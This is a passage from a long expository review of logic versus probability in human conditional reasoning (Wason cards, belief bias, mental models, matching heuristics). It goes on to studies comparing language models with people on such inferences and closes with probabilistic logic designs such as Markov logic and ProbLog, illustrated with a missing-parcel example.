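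We can see why by turning one of these puzzles into a question about probability. Suppose you are inviting some of thirty people to a party, and the guest list must meet many conditions, such as "Ann or Bob must come, or Carol must stay away". You want to know whether any guest list meets them all.

1. Give each person a probability of 1/2 of being on the list, independently of the others.
2. Add a statement to the network that is true only if every condition holds.
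3. The probability of that statement is the number of guest lists that work, divided by 2³⁰.

The probability is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that quickly found the probability in every such network would also quickly solve every such puzzle. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference can be NP-hard too, which is a problem for the obvious reply that people only approximate. Their result holds even if we accept any estimate of a conditional probability that is less than 0.5 away from the truth. One can build a network in which the probability is 0 if no guest list works and close to 1 if one does, so even a very rough estimate would show whether a working list exists.

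Imagining examples does not avoid this difficulty. To estimate how likely rain is on a wet morning, you can imagine some mornings and ignore the dry ones. But if the evidence is thirty unrelated details, each with a probability of 1/2, only about one imagined case in a billion will match them all.

In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij used such results to criticise Bayesians who had answered the charge of intractability by saying that the mind approximates. They argued that the proposed algorithms also take exponential time in the worst case, so proposing them does not answer the charge. They did not claim that brains cannot run these algorithms. They recommended finding out which restrictions make a problem easy, then checking whether the problems people solve meet those restrictions.

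This is good advice, because the proofs are about the hardest networks, and everyday ones may be much easier. When the arrows in a network form a simple tree, for example, exact inference is fast even with thousands of statements. The proofs are also no reason to prefer logic, because the party puzzle is a problem in propositional logic, and the work of checking thirty beliefs for consistency, by rules or by imagining possibilities, grows just as rapidly.

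Another reply is that people have limited time, so it can be sensible to judge from only a few memories. Suppose that on 69 per cent of mornings when the ground is wet, it rained overnight, and someone late for work sees wet ground and has to guess whether it rained. If they recall one such morning at random and assume that today is the same, they will be right 57 per cent of the time. Recalling three and following the majority would raise this to 60 per cent, and knowing the exact probability would raise it to 69. When little depends on the answer, one or two memories may be the sensible number. Edward Vul and colleagues made a general argument of this kind in 2014.

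This explains why a person might stop thinking early, but it assumes that memory readily supplies relevant cases. It also gives researchers another number to adjust, the effort of thinking, which makes it harder to answer the objection that the Bayesian account can fit any result.

The frame problem also makes it hard to find relevant cases. Oaksford and Chater accept that nobody can yet build a program that carries out a full Ramsey test, because this would require solving that problem. To suppose that it is sunny in Wimbledon, a person has to work out which other beliefs should change and which should stay the same. Oaksford and Chater think it is too early to describe how people do this, and offer a small neural network as an illustration. The modeller switches on the unit for "sunny", and the connections between units determine how likely tennis becomes. But the modeller has already done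 the hard part by deciding which facts get a unit.

Their admission shows that the Bayesian account of "if" is incomplete as a theory of mental processes. It does not support their main rivals, who say that people search for exceptions, because those rivals also have to explain how people find the relevant ones.

### Possibilities and counterexamples

By 2015 Johnson-Laird and colleagues no longer treated "if" as the material conditional. In their revised theory, "if she insulted him, he is angry" makes a claim about all four cases:

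| Case | Status |
|---|---|
| She insulted him and he is angry | possible |
| She did not insult him and he is not angry | possible |
| She did not insult him and he is angry | possible |
| She insulted him and he is not angry | impossible |

Background knowledge can remove some of these possibilities. This resolves the paradoxes of the material conditional without using probability. The premise "she didn't insult him" does not establish that the first case is possible, so the conditional does not follow from it.

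The revised theory also rules out some inferences that are both valid and p-valid, such as the step from "Pat visited England" to "Pat visited England or Italy, or both". People tend to reject this step too, since nothing in the premise shows that a visit to Italy was possible. They are much more willing to infer "Pat visited Milan or Italy" from "Pat visited Milan", because a trip to Milan is a trip to Italy.

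Bayesians can reply that people reject "England or Italy" because it is an odd thing to say when you know that Pat went to England. A bet on "England or Italy" wins whenever a bet on "England" does, so it would be foolish to prefer the bet on "England" at the same price. The oddness explains this rejection well, but "Milan or Italy" is also odd to say, and people mind it less.

A puzzle from the same article gives better evidence for mental models. Can both of these sentences be true at once?

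- Either there is a pie on the table, or else there is a cake.
- Either there is no pie on the table, or else there is a cake.

Suppose people are told "The pie is on the table or else the cake is on the table" and "The pie is not on the table or else the cake is on the table", where "or else" means that exactly one half is true. Asked whether both sentences can be true at once, most people say yes, because both make them think of a cake on the table. But if the cake is there, the first sentence requires that the pie is not, and the second requires that it is. If the cake is not there, the first requires that the pie is there, and the second requires that it is not. Johnson-Laird and colleagues predicted this mistake from the principle that people represent what is true in a possibility and neglect what is false. The Bayesian models of conditionals and syllogisms do not explain it.

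The same neglect affects judgements of probability. In another experiment, people read that a box contains at least a red marble, or else a green one and a blue one, but not all three. Most of them said the probability that the box contained a red marble and a blue one was zero, although a box with red and blue but no green fits the description. These participants seem to have imagined two possibilities, "red" and "green and blue", and based their answer on those.

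Johnson-Laird and colleagues also argue that a plain conditional cannot have a probabilistic meaning, because people distinguish "if the wine is Italian, it is red" from "if the wine is Italian, it is probably red". This distinction is a problem for anyone who thinks the two sentences mean the same, but less so for the Equation, since a speaker who leaves out "probably" may be expressing a higher conditional probability.

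### When people answer in their own words

Most experiments on uncertain reasoning ask for a number or a point on a scale, which may push people to think in probabilities. In *Reasoning beyond clicks*, Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda (2025) asked people to write their answers freely, as they would in everyday life. A pilot study with 52 people had identified six conditionals with a high conditional probability, such as "if a person receives a call, then their phone will ring", and six with a lower one, such as "if a person eats a lot of sweets, then they will develop diabetes".

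Twenty people then answered questions based on modus ponens and affirming the consequent. In a second experiment, 37 people answered the same questions without seeing the conditional, so that they read only "A person is called. Does the phone ring?" Two assistants who did not know the theories sorted more than 1,300 answers into three groups. The table gives percentages.

| Type of answer | First experiment, all | High probability | Lower probability | Second experiment, all |
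|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, such as a plain "yes" | 29.6 | 45.3 | 13.9 | 30.7 |
| Mentions a counterexample, such as a phone on silent | 41.9 | 38.0 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Uses only words such as "probably" | 28.5 | 16.6 | 40.3 | 23.5 |

Only two participants gave a numerical estimate. Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda conclude that rating scales can hide other kinds of reasoning, an effect they call "probabilistic masking", and that people express doubt mainly through counterexamples.

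The samples were small, and in the first experiment counterexamples outnumbered probability words by a statistically reliable margin only for the high-probability conditionals. The coding rule could also have favored counterexamples, because the assistants counted an answer as a counterexample if it mentioned one, even if the person had also written that the phone would probably ring. Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda suspect that their rule instead undercounted counterexamples, since a person who writes "probably" may have an exception in mind.

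A certain answer is also not necessarily a logical one. In the first experiment, people gave certain answers to 31 per cent of the modus ponens questions and 28 per cent of the affirming the consequent questions, even though logic supports neither "yes" nor "no" for affirming the consequent. Someone who thinks that a call makes a phone ring 85 per cent of the time might well write "yes" without qualification. Certain answers were also three times as common for the high-probability conditionals, as a Bayesian would expect.

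The hardest question for this study is whether counterexamples and probabilities are alternatives. People could judge how likely a phone is to ring by imagining some calls. Each imagined call where the phone stays silent would then be a counterexample and also lower the estimate. Johnson-Laird and colleagues similarly propose that a person estimates how likely a company is to make a profit by building a small model, perhaps with three companies that stay profitable and one that does not. Also, when people explain a doubt to someone else, "it could be on silent" is more helpful than "probably".

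Earlier studies disagree about how doubt grows with the number of counterexamples. Some suggest that each one lowers acceptance a little further, as we would expect if people were estimating a proportion. Others suggest that acceptance falls only after a certain number. Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda say that they cannot tell from their data which is right. Their study is good evidence that exceptions come to mind without prompting. It is also good evidence that people seldom think in explicit numbers, though few Bayesians have claimed that they do.

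### Do people sense validity?

Bayesian models of reasoning also have trouble explaining why people respond to validity. In experiments on syllogisms, for example, people gave the answer favoured by Chater and Oaksford's heuristics more often when that answer was valid.

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, automatic Type 1 processes from slow Type 2 processes that depend on working memory. Early versions attributed answers based on belief to Type 1 and logical answers to Type 2. On that view, probability could help explain quick everyday judgements, and logic could help explain careful ones.

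Later experiments seemed to show that people also sense validity quickly and without effort. Simon Handley and others asked participants to ignore logic and judge only whether a conclusion was believable. Compare these two arguments:

- If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The tumour disappears. So the cancer is cured.
- If the tumour disappears, the cancer progresses. The tumour disappears. So the cancer is cured.

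The conclusions are identical, but people rated the first as more believable. Validity also affected how much people said they liked a statement. Some psychologists, including Wim De Neys, inferred that people have logical intuitions and revised dual-process theory to include them.

Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics*, tested a simpler explanation, that people might be responding to whether the conclusion matches the wording of the conditional. The first argument's conclusion repeats part of its conditional, while the second's contradicts part of it. Arguments that affirm the consequent can separate the two explanations, because "the cancer is cured, so the tumour disappeared" is invalid whether or not its conclusion matches the conditional.

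They gave 202 students 64 arguments, 32 before a lesson in logic and 32 after it. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how much more often, in percentage points, students accepted matching conclusions than mismatched ones. A match made the argument valid in the valid forms but made no difference to validity in the invalid forms.

| What the students judged | Valid forms, before lesson | After lesson | Invalid forms, before lesson | After lesson |
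|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the conclusion follows | 81 | 78 | 81 | 50 |
| Whether the conclusion is believable | 48 | 59 | 46 | 37 |

Before the lesson, matching affected judgements of believability about equally whether or not it made the argument valid. The lesson clearly improved judgements of validity, but the changes in the bottom row were not reliable. If judgements of believability had depended on a sense of logic, the lesson should have reduced the effect of matching on the invalid forms.

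A second experiment, with 130 students, used simpler arguments and a stricter lesson. The effect of matching on invalid forms fell from 93 points to 21 when students judged whether a conclusion followed, but the lesson made no reliable difference when they judged believability. The effect was somewhat larger for valid forms (72 points) than for invalid ones (55), so a small sensitivity to validity may remain after accounting for matching.

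Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, gave people seven seconds to judge arguments with invented words, such as "if a reptile is a yesp, then it is a saig". In the first of two experiments, participants accepted 73 per cent of the valid arguments and 66 per cent of the invalid ones. In the second, they accepted 63 and 62 per cent. Neither difference was statistically reliable. The valid arguments included modus tollens, which people find hard, so participants may still be able to tell modus ponens from a fallacy.

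The same study casts doubt on another sign of logical intuition. People are usually less confident when belief and logic conflict, which researchers have taken as evidence that they notice the conflict. Kosourikhina and Handley found this pattern with valid arguments, where average confidence on a 100-point scale was 69 with a conflict and 76 without one. The pattern reversed with invalid arguments, where average confidence was 72 with a conflict and 66 without one. This makes sense if people mistakenly feel that the invalid arguments are valid, because an unbelievable conclusion then conflicts with that feeling.

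The two studies remove much of the evidence that people sense validity automatically, but they do not make probability the only explanation, because matching words is different from estimating a probability. Ghasemi and colleagues also found that judgements of validity and believability did not fit a model in which both depend on a single scale of argument strength. The students learned to reject many invalid arguments after a short lesson that told them nothing new about tumours. Oaksford and Chater attribute success on logic problems to instruction and consider it separate from the reasoning people find natural. This describes these students fairly, but it means accepting that people can follow rules of form when they have a reason to.

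### Is there one "new paradigm"?

Many psychologists call the shift from logic to degrees of belief the "new paradigm", which makes it sound more unified than it is. Johnson-Laird and colleagues compared five groups of its supporters in 2015. All five accepted the Ramsey test and the Equation, though some had reservations. Two thought that p-validity should replace ordinary validity, and three rejected this.

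Bayesians also disagree about how far Bayesian principles extend. Strict Bayesians hold that these principles set the standard for good reasoning and describe what the mind computes. Softer Bayesians use degrees of belief to describe people but do not require those beliefs to be coherent. In the Linda problem, many people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is a serious problem for the strict view but hardly affects the soft one. The soft view also predicts less, so its supporters must do more to show that it could be wrong.

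Critics of the label "new paradigm" add that there was no single old paradigm to replace. Mental logic and mental models were already rival theories, and supporters of both knew that people's beliefs affect their reasoning. On this view, the field has changed gradually, and experiments should compare particular theories instead of paradigms.

Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda recommend adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design an experiment together. In a study like theirs, the two sides would first have to agree whether the answer "probably, unless it's on silent" counts as a counterexample, a probability or both.

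## How language models judge everyday and formal inferences, 2022 to 2026

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text, most of it written by people. Its developers do not program in rules of inference or Bayes' theorem. If a model accepts modus ponens, or treats "some" as "not all", it learned to do so from the text or from later training. Psychologists can therefore compare people with language models to see which habits of inference can arise without built-in logic or probability. But the text also includes logic textbooks and decades of articles about Wason's four cards, so a model may solve a famous puzzle correctly because the answer was in its training text.

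Later training also affects how models judge inferences. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them largely on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. This training rewards strict deduction far more than guessing what a speaker meant.

### Belief bias without a believer

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues asked models and people to judge whether one sentence follows from another, judge whether a syllogism is valid, and solve the card task. Both were more accurate when the content supported the logical answer. Models presumably don't dislike any conclusion, so a similar bias can arise without the dislike that some psychologists think causes belief bias in people, though the bias in people may still have a different cause from the bias in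 models.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that models newer than those of 2022 still showed content effects in their answers about obligation and possibility. Even the best models were often inconsistent on basic inferences. For example, the models often accepted only one of "you must answer, so you may answer" and "you are not allowed to answer, so you don't have to". These are contrapositives, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other.

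### The four cards again

For *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) wrote 160 versions of the card task. Half used arbitrary rules, for example that every card with an odd number has an uppercase letter on its other side. The other half used social rules, for example that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. They tested nine models that anyone can download, and counted an answer as correct only if it named both of the right cards and no others.

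All nine models did better on the social rules than on the arbitrary ones, by 5 to 45 percentage points when the prompt included no worked examples. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved every social problem and 70 per cent of the arbitrary ones. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, solved 62.5 per cent of the social problems and 52.5 per cent of the arbitrary ones. But the social rules also made sense and the arbitrary ones did not, so familiar content may explain the difference just as well as the word "must" does.

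The individual choices are more revealing. This table shows them for arbitrary rules with a positive second part. The human figures come from the earlier experiments that Oaksford and Chater compiled.

| | Chose q (%) | Chose not-q (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70 | 5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 25 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 5 | 95 |

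Gemma made the usual human mistake even more often than people do. When the rule said "*not* an uppercase letter", which makes the uppercase card correct, Gemma chose that card 80 per cent of the time. It seems to have picked the cards that the rule mentions, which is called matching bias. With people, the value of information predicts much the same choices, so psychologists had to vary how common the cards were to separate the two explanations. Abe and colleagues did not vary this, so it is still unclear which explanation applies to models.

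The reasoning models came much closer to the logical answer, but they had thousands of words to reason before answering, while the others had to answer at once. When the researchers let the other models write out their steps, Llama's score on the social rules rose from 62.5 to 83.8 per cent, but Gemma's fell from 77.5 to 62.5 per cent.

### Where logic and everyday judgement part

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested inferences where many philosophers and linguists think everyday judgement is reasonable and standard logic gives the odd answer. This differs from the card task, where logic gives the right answer and people miss it. They wrote 20 problems for each of ten patterns, and labelled each pattern by whether it is formally valid and whether people would accept it. They then asked four reasoning models and three others whether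 each conclusion followed. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that matched the everyday label. The models in the final column wrote out their steps when prompted to.

| Inference | Valid? | Everyday label | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and if it rains, the ground is wet. So the ground is wet. | yes | accept | 100 | 100 |
| It is raining. So it is raining and cold. | no | reject | 100 | 88.3 |
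| 2 + 2 is not 5. So if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | yes | reject | 1.3 | 40 |
| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | yes | reject | 12.5 | 50 |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | no | accept | 36.3 | 80 |
| It might be raining or snowing. So it might be raining. | no | accept | 58.8 | 96.7 |
| You may take the train. So you may also not take it. | no | accept | 16.3 | 38.3 |
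| It might be raining. So it might not be raining. | no | accept | 2.5 | 41.7 |

In standard logic, "you may have cake or fruit" does not imply "you may have cake", because it requires only that one of the two is allowed, and that could be the fruit. The blue car inference is one of the paradoxes of the material conditional. In a similar problem, a reasoning model started from the fact that the Eiffel Tower is not in London, rewrote "if p then q" as "not-p or q", and concluded that if the tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece.

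Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1 each have a reasoning version and an ordinary version, which share a base model but differ in their later training. On the two patterns that are valid but odd, the reasoning version of Qwen3 agreed with the everyday label 2.5 per cent of the time and the ordinary version 66.7 per cent. For Olmo 3.1, the figures were 22.5 and 42.5 per cent. The preference for formal logic therefore seems to come mostly from the later training and not from the human text.

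The models can also give the everyday answers when asked to. On the six patterns where the labels conflict, gpt-oss-120b gave the formal answer 84 per cent of the time. It did so 48 per cent of the time when asked what people would naturally infer, and 97 per cent when asked for strict formal logic. The corresponding figures for the reasoning version of Qwen3 were 72, 24 and 99 per cent.

The everyday labels are the weak point because Ozeki and colleagues did not test them on ordinary people. They took the patterns from the academic literature, had another language model write most of the examples, and asked people trained in logic to choose the best ones. Experiments described earlier support the label for the blue car, since hardly anyone judges "if" by the material conditional. The label for the train is less secure, since someone told only that they may take the train could sensibly answer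 "undetermined", which was one of the options. The prompt also asked whether one statement "follows from" another, and a reader could reasonably interpret that phrase as a logician would.

### Mowing the lawn in four languages

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish and 25 models. In one problem, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether it is true, based on what Mary says, that Paul got €50. In another, John is not hungry, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, and the question is whether there is pizza.

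Logic doesn't determine the answer to either question. People answered no to the question about the money more than 88 per cent of the time, because they took "if" to mean "only if". They answered yes to the question about the pizza 57 per cent of the time, because people don't think that John's hunger affects whether there is a pizza in the oven.

Few models made this distinction as people do. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly followed the truth table for both kinds of sentence. Eight others treated nearly every "if" as "if and only if", which matches how people read the sentence about money but not the one about pizza. Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer 97 per cent of the time for sentences like the money one and 17 per cent of the time for sentences like the pizza one.

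The 88 per cent may be too high. A careful person could answer "no" to the question about Paul and mean only that Mary's words don't establish it. In Byrne's library experiment, where people could choose "she may or may not", only 46 per cent denied the antecedent. The researchers also sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but the models' answers only into true and false. This makes the comparison less fair to a model whose answer was undetermined.

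Reasoning models did no better or worse than the others in this study, which seems to conflict with the results on the blue car. But the study categorized models loosely, counting GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary chat model, as a reasoning model. Comparing two versions of the same base model is a better test.

The form of the question may also matter. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) examined how acceptable models find conditionals of the form "if p, then q", rather than what they infer from them. Like people's judgements, the models' judgements depended on the probability of q given p and on whether p is relevant to q, but less consistently. Larger models' judgements were not always closer to people's.

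### How likely is bad traffic?

Most everyday conclusions are only likely. If there was an accident on the highway, traffic was probably worse than usual, but everyone may have heard the news and stayed away. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) presents ProbCOPA, a dataset of 210 such inferences. For each one, 25 to 30 people rated the likelihood of the conclusion from 0 to 100. The researchers also gave each inference 30 times to eight reasoning models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6.

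The models agreed well with people about conclusions that were very likely or very unlikely, but not about those in between, because the models rarely gave intermediate ratings. A second group of people reproduced the first group's ratings well, including the intermediate ones. Asking a model to reason more or less did not significantly change its typical answer on any of the 30 inferences that the researchers rechecked.

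The models' answers also varied much less than people's, and for Gemini 3 Pro this was true of every inference. Raising the randomness of the models' output, or telling them to answer as various characters, did not bring the variation up to the human level. The gap is partly to be expected, because 30 answers from one model are more like one person answering 30 times than like 30 people. Pooling all eight models gives a fairer comparison, and it narrowed the gap but did not close it. Repeated sampling of one model is a less convincing explanation for why the models avoided middling numbers, since individual people often chose them.

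Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the models' written chains of reasoning and found alternatives in 90 of them. In one about a flat bicycle tyre, the alternative was that the owner might take it to a shop instead of pumping it up. Knauff and Gazzo Castañeda found that people also often mention exceptions when they answer in their own words. But the models still gave extreme estimates after listing exceptions, so listing exceptions does not by itself produce a moderate estimate.

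Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests. The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.6, but it gave nearly the same number every time, usually without visible reasoning, and they left it out of the main analysis.

### Teaching Bayes' theorem by example

ProbCOPA measures whether models agree with people, but not whether they revise beliefs correctly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models' belief updates with those the theorem prescribes. Larger models were more consistent (consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size), but every model changed its beliefs too little. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models shown the results of biased coin flips broadly updated as they should, and that most of the error came from poor priors. *Why Do LLMs Struggle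 in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updating in strategic games got worse as the interaction went on.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to train models directly in probabilistic reasoning. A simulated customer chooses among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model has to predict the choice. The 624 possible customers differ in their preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price.

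The researchers also wrote a program, the Bayesian assistant, that solves this problem exactly:

1. It starts by giving all 624 possible customers the same probability.
2. Suppose the customer picks a four-hour direct flight for $750 over a ten-hour one with two stops for $100. Every possible customer who would have chosen differently drops out, and the probabilities of the rest scale up to 1.
3. People who hate stops and people who hate long journeys both remain, so the assistant keeps both possibilities open and recommends the flight with the highest expected value across everyone left.

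They then trained three small models on examples of either an all-knowing assistant, which always recommended the right flight, or the Bayesian assistant, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after five rounds; guessing would score 33.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
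| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

The Bayesian assistant scored 81 per cent, and human participants, who saw only some of the customers, scored 47 per cent. The best untrained model, Llama 3 70B, scored 58 per cent. All of these models are now old, so the untrained scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

A model learns more from the Bayesian assistant, which makes mistakes, than from the all-knowing one, because the Bayesian assistant's guess always follows from the customer's choices so far. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals what the customer likes, so a model cannot learn how the all-knowing assistant found the answer. Van Steenkiste and Linzen, who worked on the study, report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that models trained only on flights also improved at recommending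 hotels and at shopping online.

Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it uses anything like Bayes' theorem, but they can also examine the numbers inside its network. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines these numbers in the trained versions of Gemma 2. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant matched it 84 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the version trained on right answers. The researchers could approximately recover the assistant's prior and posterior beliefs about the customer from the middle layers of the first version.

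A network may contain information that it does not use, so they also altered these internal beliefs, which changed the recommendations to some extent. Copying beliefs from the first version into the second made the second more Bayesian, though not as Bayesian as the first. However, how accurately they could read a model's beliefs did not predict how closely its choices followed the assistant's. The training seems to have given the model something like Bayesian beliefs, which only partly control its recommendations.

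### Whether models should match people

Training on human choices would have been a poor way to improve the flight recommendations, since people got fewer than half right. It would also teach a model to turn over the wrong cards, as most people do. Estimates of whether traffic gets worse after an accident should be judged against how often it does, which ProbCOPA does not record. If the models' extreme estimates were closer to the true frequencies than people's, matching people would make the models less accurate. Someone who uses a model in place of survey participants needs its answers to vary as people's do, but that variation is unnecessary for a person asking about their own journey.

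People's usage determines what words convey. A parent who says "you may have cake or fruit" has offered the cake, even though that inference is not valid in standard logic, and a language model that rejects it has misinterpreted the parent.

It is not always clear which kind of question an experiment involves. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people and four models sentences such as "if Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" and asked how likely it was that Jack has a wetsuit. The small model Qwen2.5 7B ranked the sentences most like people did, with a correlation of 0.38 when the sentences came with a little background. GPT-5 showed no reliable correlation. But when another model graded the explanations against a checklist drawn from linguistic theory, GPT-5 met 63 per cent of the criteria and Qwen met 39 per cent.

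GPT-5 gave the same rating, 6 out of 7, to Jack's wetsuit and to Sara's in "if Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". Azin and colleagues count this as a failure to notice that coffee has nothing to do with wetsuits, and people did give lower ratings when the two parts were unrelated. But the instructions said to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable. The theory behind the experiment implies that a listener who sees no link between coffee and wetsuits should conclude that Sara owns a wetsuit whether or not she likes coffee. By that standard GPT-5 answered well, and the people may have been rating how common wetsuits are.

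## Designing a reasoning system: what to give to logic and what to probability, 1990 to 2026

Designers of reasoning systems can write rules, assign probabilities, use a language model or combine these, and judge the result by how well it works, without having to choose one account of human thought. We can compare the options on a household problem. A courier's website lists a parcel as delivered, but it is not at the door. The parcel's owner asks an assistant program where it is and whether to order a replacement.

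### One missing parcel, three designs

A designer who prefers logic might start with the rule that if the courier has recorded a delivery, the parcel is at the door. The owner can see that it is not, so the rule has to be a default, which gives way to conflicting facts. But then the assistant has nothing to conclude, and the designer must add a rule for this case:

If the courier has recorded a delivery and the parcel is not at the door, then a neighbour has it, or it is still in the van because the driver recorded it early, or someone has stolen it.

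The assistant can now work out by elimination that if the neighbours don't have the parcel and it isn't in the van, someone has stolen it. Each step is valid, and the owner can read the rules that led to the conclusion. But if the owner's daughter carried the parcel indoors and nobody listed that exception, the assistant will still conclude that it was stolen.

The designer of a Bayesian network lists the same possibilities and assigns them probabilities. Suppose drivers leave a card four times in five when a neighbour takes in a parcel, and never otherwise. The owner finds neither a parcel nor a card.

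| Where the parcel is | Probability after a recorded delivery | Chance of no parcel at the door and no card | Multiplied | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a neighbour | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Still in the van | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Stolen | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The van is the best guess, so the owner should probably wait. Suppose that nine in ten parcels recorded early arrive by the next morning. If this one has not arrived by then, the figure for the van falls from 0.03 to 0.003, and theft becomes the most likely explanation, at 0.61.

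A courier company could take these numbers from its records, but most owners would have to invent them. If thieves take 4 per cent of recorded deliveries instead of 2, theft is already the best guess on the first day, with a probability of 0.50. Few people know which figure is right for their street. The network also assigns zero probability to the explanation involving the daughter. Adding a row for "something else" would help, but the designer would have to guess how often unknown causes leave a card.

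A language model can suggest explanations that nobody has listed, such as the daughter, the side gate, a similar address in the next street, or an order that the shop split into two boxes. It is less reliable at weighing them. Kamath and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely give middling likelihoods, yet on the first day no explanation in the table has a probability above 0.50.

### Rules with weights

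One way to combine logic and probability is to let situations break rules at a price. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov Logic Networks*, attached a weight to each rule. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013) gives the formula for the probability of a situation:

P(situation) = e^(total weight of the rules it satisfies) / Z

Z is the sum of the top line over all possible situations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The designer can also make some rules hard, and any situation that breaks a hard rule has probability 0.

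Weighting the rules settles conflicts that default logic leaves open. Suppose "Quakers are pacifists" has a weight of 1 and "Republicans are not pacifists" has a weight of 2. Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. If he is a pacifist, he satisfies only the Quaker rule and scores e¹, or about 2.7. If he is not, he satisfies only the Republican rule and scores e², or about 7.4. The probability that he is a pacifist is therefore 2.7 / 10.1, or about 0.27.

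Weights are hard to choose by hand, partly because "if" in these rules is the material conditional. For example, giving the single rule "if the courier has recorded a delivery, the parcel is at the door" a weight of 2.2 makes the score for satisfying it 9.

| Delivery recorded | At the door | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 9 | 0.32 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.04 |
| no | yes | 9 | 0.32 |
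| no | no | 9 | 0.32 |

The probability that the parcel is at the door, given a recorded delivery, is 0.9, as the designer presumably wanted. But the probability of a recorded delivery has dropped from 0.5 to 0.36, because parcels without one satisfy the rule automatically. The designer can correct this with another weighted statement, but that may change other probabilities. Richardson and Domingos avoided the problem by learning weights from databases, and tried the method on data about a university.

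*Using Abduction in Markov Logic Networks for Root Cause Analysis* (2015) applies Markov logic to tracing a fault back to its cause, a problem much like that of the parcel. It distinguishes between asking which complete situation is most probable and asking how probable a particular statement is. An owner who asks only for the most probable situation will get the answer "in the van", and may not realise that this answer has an even chance of being wrong.

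ProbLog, which Luc De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced in 2007, keeps the rules strict and makes the facts uncertain. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) defines a ProbLog program as logical rules and a set of basic facts, each with its own probability. The facts are independent of each other.

For the parcel, the basic facts could be that a neighbour took it in (0.05), that the driver recorded it early (0.03) and that a thief came by (0.02). Under the rules, the parcel is missing if any of these is true. It is at the door in only one of the eight combinations of true and false, the one where all three facts are false. That combination has a probability of 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 0.903. So the parcel is missing with probability 0.097, and the probability that a thief came by, given that it is missing, is 0.02 / 0.097, or 0.21.

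Thirty such facts have more than a billion combinations. ProbLog uses shortcuts, but *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that exact answers still require a lot of computation for large collections of knowledge. Peharz describes many probabilistic models as easy to represent but "hard to run", and recommends probabilistic circuits instead. These are networks of additions and multiplications, built under restrictions that make computing an exact answer take about as much work as computing a neural network's output. However, the designer has to find a model that obeys the restrictions.

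### Letting a language model supply the probabilities

Neither Markov logic nor ProbLog can process English or estimate how likely a fact is without data. *OrLog* (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model for both tasks to answer searches such as "museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums".

1. An ordinary search engine finds 20 candidates.
2. A language model splits the request into simple statements ("it is a museum", "it is in Paris") joined by "and", "or" and "not".
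3. For each candidate and each statement, a language model compares "True" and "False" as the next word, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
4. ProbLog combines the scores, and the system ranks the candidates by the result.

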